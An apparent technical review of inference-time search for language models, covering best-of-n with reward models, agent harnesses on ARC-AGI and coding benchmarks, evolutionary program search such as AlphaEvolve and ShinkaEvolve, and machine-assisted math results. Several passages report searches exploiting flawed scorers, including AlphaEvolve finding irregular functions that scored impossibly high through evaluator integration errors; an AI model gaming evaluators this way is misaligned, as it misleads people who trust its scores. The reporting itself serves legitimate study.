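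They tested this by generating about 20,000 answers per question and applying best-of-n with n = 8,192. They also tried a more cautious rule that doesn't automatically take the top answer. It picks at random among answers that score above a threshold and favors the higher ones. A setting fixes how many times more likely the rule can make any answer, so beyond a certain point extra samples no longer add to the risk. The table shows how each rule changed the accuracy of Phi-3-Mini, a small model from Microsoft, on grade-school math problems, relative to the model's accuracy without selection:

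| Scorer (parameters) | Best of 8,192 | Cautious rule |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ARMO-RM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +12.4% |

With the weakest scorer, the system drew 8,192 samples per question and still did worse than a single unchecked answer. Best-of-n worked well with the two strongest scorers, and the cautious rule made no clear difference there. The comparison somewhat favors the cautious rule, because Huang and colleagues used its best setting but kept n fixed at 8,192 for best-of-n.

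Aouad and colleagues asked how much a scorer improves with more training data. They used a 70-billion-parameter scorer in place of human judgment and trained scorers of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. For each trained scorer, they tried values of n up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest true quality reached.

The peak rose roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. √(log M) grows by only about 40% when M increases 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest scorer, log M fit the results almost as well, but for the larger scorers the square root fit better. The theory behind the formula treats each comparison as information about the two answers compared, so M comparisons cover at most 2M answers. The best of those is only slightly better than the best of a much smaller number.

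The theory also implies that the number of samples worth drawing grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. Drawing fewer leaves some of the scorer's information unused, and drawing more risks selecting for the scorer's mistakes. Aouad and colleagues haven't yet tested this with human preferences, which may be less consistent than those of a single large model.

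## Search programs and harnesses built around a model

Best-of-n discards failed attempts, even those that nearly worked. For long tasks, developers usually run the model inside a harness, or scaffold, a program that supplies the model's prompts, tools and memory and controls when it retries or stops. A harness can build on partial solutions, pass error messages back to the model and record what it has already tried.

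### What the program decides and what the model decides

Suppose the task is to make 24 from the numbers 2, 4, 7 and 10, using each once. A model that starts with 10 + 7 has 2, 4 and 17 left, and no combination of those gives 24. Starting with 10 − 7 leaves 2, 3 and 4, which multiply to 24. In a tree search, the program prompts the model for several possible first steps, keeps the promising ones, prompts it for further steps from each, and backs up to an earlier point when a branch fails. The model proposes the steps and often rates them, while the program sets how many branches to open and when to abandon one. Tree of Thoughts applied tree search to language models in 2023, and DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero had earlier searched through Go moves in a similar way.

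Searching step by step can achieve far more than sampling complete answers. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right one time in ten. A complete answer is right once in ten billion samples, and best-of-n with 100 samples can raise that chance at most a hundredfold, or 6.6 bits. But if the program can recognize a right step as soon as the model proposes it, each step takes ten tries on average. With 100 tries for the whole solution, the search succeeds a little over half the time, so the loop contributes about 32 bits. This gain depends on checking each step, and few tasks come with a test for partial solutions. If the model has to rate the steps itself, many of those bits depend on its judgment.

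In programming, a harness can run the model's code and return the error message. The harness controls when to run the tests and how much of the output to pass on, while the model determines what to change. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured the effect of even a minimal message. They gave ten coding agents 280 chains of 20 requests, taken from the histories of real software projects, with each request building on code the agent had already written. Without feedback on whether their work passed a set of hidden tests, the agents completed 51% of the chains on average. When they were told after each failed request that verification had failed, and given one chance to repair the code, they completed 59%.

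That message contains very little information, but it is information the agents didn't have. When Cuadron and Gupta asked agents whether a finished piece of code was correct, they were right 53% of the time. The message raised scores by 1 to 22 points, depending on the model, but the repairs also broke previously passing tests in more of the chains.

A model has access to earlier calls only through what the harness includes in its prompt, so the system needs a way to select what goes into each prompt and to handle a history that grows too long. A simple program deletes the oldest messages. Another may have the model write a summary, in which case the program controls when to summarize and the model selects what to keep. Similarly, a program can split a task in advance, or it can let the model divide the task by starting sub-agents, which are further runs of a model with narrower instructions.

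At least some of the ability to recover from errors must come from the model. In the chains of requests, all ten models ran in the same simple harness without feedback, yet the share of failed tests that each eventually repaired ranged from 14% to 33%. This doesn't fit well with *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which describes the harness as the controller and the model as a component it governs, and so treats adapting and recovering from errors as properties of the harness.

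### GPT-6 Astra with and without its earlier reasoning

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The games come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal, and the score depends on how many actions they take compared with people. Playing is closer to control than to selection because each action changes the game and counts towards the total. Players also have to remember their early discoveries to use them later.

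In July 2026, OpenAI complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with summaries, a feature it calls compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, answered that general settings available to every customer are fair if the tester reports them along with the cost. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format.

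ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, both ways in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two set-ups. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward notes of its own choosing. The Provider Adapter harness preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction for long conversations. These are the scores on games that ARC Prize keeps out of public view:

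| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best Provider Adapter run also cost less than the best Standard harness run, at $18,817 compared with $26,098. ARC Prize reports only runs with both features, so it is unclear which helped more. With reasoning effort set to "none", there should have been little hidden reasoning to preserve, so the handling of long histories may account for much of the gap.

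OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presented 99.9% as the ceiling of the benchmark. Astra reached that score with features OpenAI designed for it, and scored 62.7% in the Standard harness. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under identical conditions, and the other kind of score to show how well a model does with its provider's features. It believes that a future AI with general human abilities should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, and it doesn't claim that Astra is such a system. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the comparable figure for Astra is 62.7%.

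TNW's headline overstates the Provider Adapter's role. The adapter gives Astra access to what it has already seen and worked out, but doesn't propose or rate moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% with similar settings, although on a different set of games, so good memory alone isn't enough. Astra still has to solve the games, and the gap in its scores shows how much it loses without its earlier work.

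### Twenty-nine candidates for each puzzle

ARC-AGI-2, the previous benchmark in the series, consists of static puzzles. Each one shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The solver gets two guesses but can try out any number of answers beforehand, so a harness can select which answers to submit.

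The leading system in February 2026 came from an independent researcher. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes how it draws up to 29 candidate answers from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Some candidates come from a text version of the puzzle, some from a picture, and some from programs that the models write to transform the grid. Three runs of GPT-5.2 then judge the candidates. Each run reads the reasoning behind all of them side by side and selects the two answers it rates highest, and a points system determines the final guesses.

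The system solved 72.9% of the puzzles at $38.99 each. GPT-5.2 alone, at its highest reasoning setting, solved 52.9% at $1.90 each, so the search added 20 percentage points at about 20 times the cost. Claude Opus 4.5 alone solved 37.6%. The leaderboard lists the 54.0% entry for Gemini 3 Pro as a refinement system built by another company, Poetiq, although Land presents it as the score of a standalone model.

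Land's analysis of a run on the public puzzles helps show where that gain came from. In 144 of the run's 167 test grids, at least one candidate was right. The full system got 128 right, and Land's figures imply that a majority vote among the same candidates would have got 120. By reading the reasoning, the judges recovered seven correct answers that the vote would have missed, including one where 12 candidates agreed on one wrong answer and eight on another. They solved one more by combining pieces of several wrong answers.

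Most of the improvement probably came from generating many varied candidates, and less from judging them well. The judging also relied on GPT-5.2, which had produced up to 21 of the 29 candidates. Land's program set the number of attempts, the formats and the points, but it had no independent way to recognize a right answer.

Land also found that repeatedly refining answers lowered accuracy, because the candidates became too similar. Feedback from hidden tests helped the coding agents because it gave them new information, which a model doesn't get when it revises its own guess about a puzzle.

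Later models have passed 72.9%. Land had already noted that models released after the system's submission in December 2025 had narrowed the gap at a fraction of the cost, and expected a fixed search program to add less as the models inside it improve.

### Changing only the model or only the harness

The two ARC cases each compare a few well-chosen systems. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of harnesses more generally by running three models in three harnesses on 642 programming tasks. One harness, mini-swe-agent, gives the model only a command line, while Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files. Switching harnesses changed the success rate by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. Differences between tasks accounted for 32% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, differences between models for 2.7%,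 and differences between harnesses for 0.3%. Most of the rest was variation from one run to the next.

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, tested two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Switching harnesses changed scores by 0 to 8 points and switching models changed them by 4 to 10, though with so few tasks many of these gaps could be due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the harness often matters more than the model when the models are of similar ability and the tasks are long. They cite results on SWE-bench Pro, an earlier version of the benchmark that Dan and colleagues repaired. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, its developer's own harness, a gain of 9.5 points. The scores of six leading models in the standard harness differed by at most 4.9 points.

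| | Harness changed, same model | Model changed, same harness |
|---|---|---|
| Dan and colleagues | 0.9–7.5 points | 6.1–12.5 points |
| Vats and Golev | 0–8 points | 4–10 points |
| Zhang and colleagues | 9.5 points | 4.9 points |

Lewontin's warning about shares of variation applies here. Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to models of similar ability, so the difference between models was likely to be small. Cuadron and Gupta tested a wider range of models, and their ten models completed between 39% and 67% of the chains with the same harness. In Dan and colleagues' tests, most runs succeeded, so a better harness had little room to help. None of these results gives a general figure for how much the harness contributes.

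Harnesses can also change which model ranks highest. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimates how well rankings on 22 benchmarks would hold up under new conditions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of particular model-harness pairs scored 0.94 to 0.99. Rankings of the models themselves scored 0.15 to 0.84, and even an unlimited number of extra tasks would raise those scores by at most about 0.10. More tasks can't make up for the small number of harnesses, which was only two or three for many of the benchmarks.

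The effect also appears outside programming. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, solved 10 of 15 customer service tasks from *τ-bench* in one harness and 6 in another, though this sample is very small.

Success rates also don't measure much of what a harness changes, such as how many tokens (the small units of text that models process) it uses and how it fails. In Vats and Golev's tests, OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, another harness, although the two may count tokens slightly differently. OpenHands-SDK, which has explicit verification steps, submitted plausible but wrong solutions in 14 of 100 runs, while the other two never did.

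### Harnesses that models write

In all these comparisons, people chose the harness before the model started, but that choice can now be automated. Zhang and colleagues cite several methods that search for better harness code. One of them, AHE, raised GPT-5.4's score on a set of command-line tasks from 69.7% to 77.0%. Extra machinery doesn't always help, and some evolved harnesses have lost to a simple majority vote. In ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026), one winning entry got its best score with all of its extra machinery turned off.

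A model can also build parts of its harness while it works. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes such a set-up for Claude Opus 5. A fixed program writes the current state of the game to a file and adds it to a log. When the program runs out of listed moves, it calls the model for more, then checks and plays them. When called, the model can search the log and write and run its own scripts. It wrote 734 scripts over 25 games.

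Strands has a self-reported score of 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3, compared with the model's official 30.16%. The benchmark has 25 public games, so the two scores probably come from different games. The program turns the game's grid into text and prescribes a format for the moves, which would probably break Chollet's rule against using knowledge of the benchmark's format.

ARC Prize saw similar behavior when it ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets the model run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find its way through the maze. It then added programs for combat and for moving patrols, and a script that compared its predictions with what happened in the game. For other games, it wrote search algorithms and planners.

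A search algorithm that Astra writes during a game runs outside the model, as Land's program does. Without Land's program, GPT-5.2 would go back to giving single answers, but Astra could probably write another maze solver if someone deleted the first one mid-game. The replacement test would then understate the solver's importance unless the engineer also stopped Astra from running code, which would remove every other tool it might build.

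## Evolutionary search guided by a language model

Astra wrote its maze solver to win one game, but an outer loop can also be used when the program itself is the goal. The loop keeps the best versions so far and prompts a model to change them. This approach began with Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023). *CODEEVOLVE* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) credits FunSearch with first showing that such a search can beat human solutions. FunSearch rewrote one function at a time and needed a great many attempts. According to *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026), one of its results took two million programs and $800 to $1,400 of computing. Its successor, AlphaEvolve (2025), can change much larger pieces of code, and several teams have since built open versions of it.

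### One generation

Google DeepMind hasn't released AlphaEvolve's code, but *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes an open system that follows the same basic steps. One of its test problems is to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 and make the sum of their radii as large as possible. A person first writes a description of the problem, a starting program and a scorer. Each program has to output the circles' positions and sizes. The scorer checks that no circles overlap or cross the edge of the square, then adds up the radii.

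Each generation begins with the choice of a parent from an archive of programs that have already run. ShinkaEvolve splits the archive into groups called islands, which develop mostly separately so that one early success doesn't crowd out other ideas. It picks an island at random, then picks a parent from it with probability proportional to:

σ(λ(F − M)) × 1/(1 + N)

F is the program's score, M is the median score on the island, and N is the number of offspring the program already has. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and λ sets how strongly the choice favors high scores. A program with no offspring is four times as likely to become the parent as one with the same score and three offspring.

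The system then puts the parent, its score and a few other archived programs into a prompt. It asks a language model to edit part of the parent, rewrite all of it, or combine it with another program. If the result is nearly identical to a program on the same island, the system can reject it before running it. Otherwise it runs the new program, scores the output, and stores the program with its score. The archive has a fixed size, so weaker programs eventually drop out. Now and then the system copies programs from one island to another.

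The model generates changes to programs, while the search loop chooses which programs it modifies and which ones survive. The loop selects only by score, so it will also keep a program that scores well by exploiting a flaw in the scorer.

### Cumulative selection

Suppose a good program needs ten improvements, and the model has a 1% chance of making each one in a given draw. If the improvements are independent, the chance of getting all ten in a single draw is 10⁻²⁰. Best-of-n with 1,000 draws raises that to at most 10⁻¹⁷.

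Now suppose each improvement raises the score and the archive keeps it. The search then takes 100 draws on average to find each improvement, or about 1,000 to find all ten. With exactly 1,000 draws, cumulative selection finds all ten about 54% of the time. The loop then contributes about 66 bits, while best-of-n with the same number of draws can contribute at most 10. The factor-of-n limit applies to each round separately, so ten rounds of 100 draws can multiply the chance of success by up to 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰.

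Tree search made a similar gain by checking single steps, which few tasks allow. An evolutionary search doesn't need to test unfinished answers, because every program in the archive is complete and has a score. But it does need the score to rise along the way. If two of the ten improvements help only when they occur together, the search has to find both in one draw. That takes 10,000 draws on average and brings the total to 10,800.

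The gain also depends on improvements being rare. If the model made each one half the time, all ten would appear together in about one draw in a thousand. Best-of-n with 1,000 draws would succeed 62% of the time without carrying any improvements from one draw to the next. Cumulative selection would need about 20 draws, but someone able to run 1,000 might not notice much difference.

Assumpção and colleagues measured how often a model's changes improve a program. On three problems, between 16% and 28% of the programs made by refining a strong parent scored higher than the parent. The rate falls as programs get better. When their system refined packings of 32 circles, 74% of changes to the weakest quarter of programs were improvements, compared with 13% for the best quarter. Most changes were also large, with between 86% and 94% of edits covering at least four fifths of the parent's editable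 code, though a program rewritten this heavily may still use the parent's main idea.

### Simpler loops on a $20 budget

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler ways of using a model, to test whether they can replace its outer loop. The comparison uses nine of the mathematical problems that AlphaEvolve's developers had used. A candidate solution to each problem is a set of numbers, such as the coordinates of points or the heights of a step function, from which a short check computes a mathematical bound.

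The first method, independent sampling, was best-of-n with up to 2,000 programs. The second, sequential method drew 20 programs, then 20 more with three earlier programs and their scores added to the prompt. It repeated this for ten generations before starting over. It chose the three programs at random from those in the last generation that had run without errors. The loop did not favor programs with better scores, but the model may have built on the better examples because their scores were in the prompt.

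Every method had $20 per problem, the same minimal prompt, and models from Google's Gemini 2.5 family. The table adds AlphaEvolve's published results, which came from an unknown and probably much larger budget:

| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
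| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős minimum overlap | lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance | lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles | higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
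| Circle packing | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the sequential method did so on six. All three methods tied on two of the problems, perhaps because they had all reached the best value that the problem's set-up allowed. On the other seven, independent sampling won two and lost five, so it was somewhat worse than evolution on this set. The sequential method won four and lost three, which is more surprising because it has no rule for preferring better programs, while ShinkaEvolve has several.

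The simple methods also did well on other kinds of tasks. Both beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten hard optimization problems when each method could write 50 programs per problem. One of these problems was to draw a polygon around as many of one kind of fish and as few of another as possible. The sequential method also matched or beat AIDE, an evolutionary system built for machine learning competitions, in six of ten such competitions with a 24-hour limit. Independent sampling did so in only two, even with an added step that let the model fix programs that crashed. Seeing earlier attempts seems to matter more in these competitions than on the mathematical problems.

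### Search inside the candidate programs

Independent sampling may do well partly because each sampled program can run its own search. Gideoni and colleagues let every program run for up to five minutes, which it can use to try many arrangements of circles and return only the best one. The program that Lange and colleagues obtained for circle packing starts from a spiral arrangement and improves it with SLSQP, a standard numerical optimizer. It also uses simulated annealing, which makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse arrangement to avoid getting stuck.

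The optimization happens in at least three places. The model writes programs, the outer loop selects among them, and each program may run a numerical optimizer that long predates language models. Replacing evolution with independent sampling removes only part of the outer loop's selection and leaves the numerical search intact.

*ImprovEvolve* (Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2026) changed what the model writes and left the evolutionary loop unchanged. Usually the model writes a complete optimizer. In *ImprovEvolve*, it writes three functions, which create a starting arrangement, improve an arrangement and disturb an arrangement. A fixed program then alternates between disturbing and improving, and keeps a new arrangement only if it is at least as good as the old one. The test was to pack 11 equal hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon. With the same evolutionary settings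 and time limits, the usual approach reached a side length of 3.9296 and *ImprovEvolve* reached 3.9245, a new record.

### Hints and better formulations

ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing gives the best known total, suggests larger circles in the middle and smaller ones at the edges, and recommends particular optimization routines. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve three times with this prompt, and all three runs found its best known packing. With a prompt that gave only the task and some code for checking answers, one of three runs found it. With so few runs, the difference could be due to chance. If the prompt made no difference and four of the six runs succeeded, all three runs with the standard prompt would be among those four one time in five.

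The same hints made the simple methods worse. Independent sampling's score fell from 2.632 to 2.626 and the sequential method's from 2.636 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the developers wrote the hints after seeing which errors ShinkaEvolve tends to make. In an earlier version of their experiment, they gave independent sampling an exact routine for finding the largest radii for given centers, and it found ShinkaEvolve's best packing within 1,000 samples. When two systems use different prompts, a comparison can credit one of them with its developers' knowledge.

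How people formulate the problem can matter even more. For the uncertainty inequality, the programs search for the weights in a sum of fixed mathematical functions. The original formulation allowed four terms, and every method improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight terms and rescaled the functions to avoid numerical errors. ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482 for the same $20. This change improved the bound roughly twenty times as much as any search had under the original formulation. Restricting a problem had the opposite effect. With circle radii capped at 0.1, all three methods reached the same total of 2.514.

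Gideoni and colleagues conclude that the choice of search space matters far more than the search algorithm. The results on the uncertainty inequality support this well, because every method had probably found the best answer that the four terms allowed. The conclusion is less convincing for problems where the methods reached different answers, because at least some of them could have improved without any change to the formulation.

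### Evolved harnesses and lucky scores

Gideoni and colleagues also compared ShinkaEvolve with independent sampling and an earlier system called ADAS. They used each method to design a harness for GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, to answer questions from AIME, a high school math competition. A harness could call the model up to ten times per question. Each method tested its candidates three times on the 30 questions from 2024 and selected the most accurate. The researchers then tested the selected harnesses on the questions from 2025.

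All of them did worse than a harness that takes a majority vote among several answers. Their accuracy fell by more than ten points between the two years, and the majority vote's fell by about five. The 2025 questions are probably harder, which would explain the part of the drop common to both.

The rest seems to come from selecting on a noisy score. The paper's figures imply that a typical harness's measured accuracy varies by about two points from one such test to the next. The highest-scoring of 50 equally good harnesses would then look about five points better than it was. The selected harnesses scored lower on the 2024 questions when Gideoni and colleagues tested them ten times instead of three, and ShinkaEvolve's harness did no better than the one from independent sampling. Lange and colleagues had reported that their harness clearly beat majority voting.

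Results improved when Gideoni and colleagues retested the most promising fifth of the independent samples before choosing one. The harness they chose was about as accurate as a majority vote among ten answers.

### Ablations that favor evolution

Developers of evolutionary systems have tested their own loops by ablation, removing or simplifying one part at a time. Lange and colleagues did this on circle packing, comparing ways to choose which program to change next. Always changing the original program gave the worst results. Always changing the best program so far worked well at first but soon stalled. The rule that weighs a program's score against its number of offspring did best. Rejecting near copies also helped substantially.

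Assumpção and colleagues compared their full system with a simpler evolutionary loop and a version with no evolution, running each three times. Only the full system beat AlphaEvolve's result for packing 32 circles. For 26 circles, the simpler loop needed more than twice as many programs to match it. The full system found the best single solution on every problem and had the best average on all but two.

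These results seem to contradict those of Gideoni and colleagues, but differences between the comparisons could explain why. In both ablations, the version without evolution kept asking the model to change the same starting program, while Gideoni and colleagues had their model write new programs from scratch. Lange and colleagues also probably used the prompt with the hints, which made independent sampling worse in the later tests. Assumpção and colleagues used Qwen3-Coder-30B, a weaker model than the Gemini 2.5 Pro used for the simple methods. A weaker model makes each improvement less often, so it has more to gain from cumulative selection. Neither team tested this directly.

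The details of the loop can affect its results. *TurboEvolve* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) ran each of four evolutionary systems five times at equal cost, and its own system had the best average on all eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash. That system asks the model for several different programs in one reply. On the paper's version of the uncertainty inequality, where lower is better, it averaged 0.331, compared with 0.347 when it asked for the programs in separate calls. Both versions tested about 800 programs, so the advantage didn't come from trying more of them. However, the paper didn't test a loop without evolution.

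Smith's results suggest the opposite. He built a loop in which a model states a hypothesis, predicts the result, writes code, tests it and explains any difference from the prediction. It produced a good algorithm for finding recurring patterns in DNA. He then compared ten versions of the loop with independent samples from the same model. Seven failed to beat the samples, and the full loop did worse than them while using seven to eight times as many tokens. The best version showed the model only the problem, the interface and its last attempt. He tested only one task and one model, but the finding is consistent with the strong performance of the sequential method, which is almost as simple.

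### Single runs, budgets and starting points

Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, because testing all three methods cost over $70 each time. They resampled the programs produced by the simple methods to estimate how much luck affected those methods, but kept ShinkaEvolve's single result fixed. Repeated runs can differ a lot. Assumpção and colleagues ran their system three times on the second autocorrelation inequality and got about 0.84, 0.85 and 0.90. The gap between ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling on that problem was only 0.02. Another run of ShinkaEvolve might have changed the ranking of the methods on several problems, in either direction.

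A budget of $20 may also be too small to show what evolution can do, because the advantage of cumulative selection can grow with each round. Gideoni and colleagues expect their findings to hold for much larger budgets. They cite later work on proving open theorems, in which a very simple loop was competitive with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment. But that loop was a form of evolution, so the result supports simple evolution and provides little evidence about independent sampling.

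Results on the second autocorrelation inequality suggest there was more to find. AlphaEvolve later raised its own result from 0.8962 to 0.9610, using a step function with 50,000 steps. Extra spending can't fully explain the improvement, because Yang and colleagues' TurboEvolve reached 0.937 in the best of five runs costing about $6.50 each. Their prompts and time limits may have differed.

The largest gap is in the kissing number, the maximum number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In two dimensions the answer is six, as with coins around a coin. In 11 dimensions, mathematicians already had an arrangement of 592, and AlphaEvolve found one of 593. Both simple methods stopped at 438. ShinkaEvolve, which is also evolutionary, reached only 402 with the same $20 budget, so the gap alone is not strong evidence for evolution.

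Prior knowledge could account for much of the difference. Gideoni and colleagues note that models tend to build an arrangement from scratch in their first answers instead of extending a known one. A search that starts from the known arrangement of 592 spheres has to find room for one more, without first rediscovering the decades of mathematics behind it. They believe AlphaEvolve had more expert knowledge and a larger budget. Measuring how much its evolutionary loop added would require running independent sampling with AlphaEvolve's budget, prompt and starting program.

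## Who or what deserves credit for a discovery

AlphaEvolve's record arrangement of 593 spheres depended on people as well as a language model. Mathematicians had posed the problem and found the earlier arrangement of 592, researchers wrote the evaluator, and people recognized that the result was new. Most machine-assisted discoveries combine the same four contributions: posing the problem, writing the evaluator, proposing candidates, and selecting and interpreting the results.

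### A faster way to multiply matrices

The textbook method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, or grids of numbers, takes 64 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen published a method that needs 49. In 2025, AlphaEvolve found a method for complex numbers that needs 48. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) traces this and other advances back to FunSearch.

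Strassen and his successors had posed the problem and set the number to beat. Google DeepMind's researchers supplied the evaluator, which can be exact here because multiplying out the 48 products shows whether they combine into the right answer. The language models proposed programs that searched for such products numerically, so the proposals came partly from ordinary numerical optimization. The loop kept the best programs, and the result needed little interpretation because it lowered the number of products from 49 to 48.

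Evaluators are often much harder to write. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. In their first attempt, they let it propose any mathematical function, and it kept finding highly irregular ones that got impossibly high scores by exploiting errors in the evaluator's numerical integration. On a later problem, which asks for cylinders that all touch each other, they based the score on distances rather than on the number of touching cylinders. This rewarded near misses, and the search went faster and got further.

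In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) used an open version of AlphaEvolve to fill a grid with as many ones as possible without letting any three rows and three columns meet only in ones. They posed the problem as a grid because language models struggle with networks, the form mathematicians often use. They also quadrupled the reward for beating the best count so far, discouraged programs that only searched at random, and used a stronger model in the later rounds.

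The system helped settle the exact maximum for three grid sizes, including 116 ones in an 11 × 21 grid, at $15 to $30 per size. Its contribution to the 11 × 21 result was to find a grid with 116 ones. Other mathematicians had already proved that no grid of that size could hold more.

### When expert advice decided the outcome

A difference basis is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to some n. For example, {0, 1, 4, 6} is a difference basis for n = 6. The aim is to cover a long range with few numbers, so mathematicians score a set by squaring its size and dividing by n, with lower scores being better. The example set scores 16/6, or about 2.67. The best known score was 2.6571, from a set of 128 numbers that covers everything up to 6,166.

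AlphaEvolve couldn't beat this score until Georgiev and colleagues gave it correct code for Singer difference sets, an established construction. It then reached 2.6390. The advice was decisive, but AlphaEvolve's own contribution is less clear, because they don't report what an ordinary search program would have achieved with the same code. A literature search built on Gemini 2.5 had suggested the problem, so even posing it was partly automated.

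Advice can also be decisive without including a method. A Nikodym set is a set of points in a finite plane such that every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The aim is to leave out as many of the plane's q² points as possible. When q is a perfect square, mathematicians already knew how to leave out about q^(3/2) points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve left out only on the order of q log q, about eleven times fewer at q = 10,201, ignoring constant factors. The researchers then told it that q^(3/2) was possible, but not how to achieve it. It immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number and eventually matched the known result.

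AlphaEvolve received no hints on one form of the Kakeya needle problem. The task is to slide a number of thin triangles, each leaning at a different angle, along a line so that they overlap and together cover as little area as possible. Within five to ten rounds, or about one to two hours, AlphaEvolve beat a published construction by the mathematician Uri Keich.

Each of those arrangements was for a fixed number of triangles. When the researchers asked for a readable rule that works for any number, AlphaEvolve's rules did worse than Keich's for large numbers. The researchers then suggested Keich's construction as a starting point, and AlphaEvolve produced variants that also handled numbers his construction doesn't cover. So whether AlphaEvolve needed expert advice depended on which version of the question people posed. Gideoni and colleagues similarly found that the formulation of a problem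 can matter more than the search method.

### Why the number of attempts matters

Suppose two companies each announce that their model has solved five open problems. One company tried ten problems, and the other tried five thousand. The proofs may be equally good, but the first model is far more reliable, and the second company's result depended much more on selection. Readers who hear only about the five successes can't tell the two cases apart.

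The mathematician Terence Tao, a co-author of the AlphaEvolve study, raised this problem in a 2026 lecture: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, quote him and try to fix it with a list of math problems chosen in advance. Bloom runs a website that catalogs the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He selected 68 statements from the 652 problems that were still open, picking ones that he considered especially interesting and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

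Five models each got one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture in that run, but the attempt cost $405, so the result didn't count.

The non-profit Epoch AI, which ran the benchmark, then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets. Across all attempts, it solved five problems:

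| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

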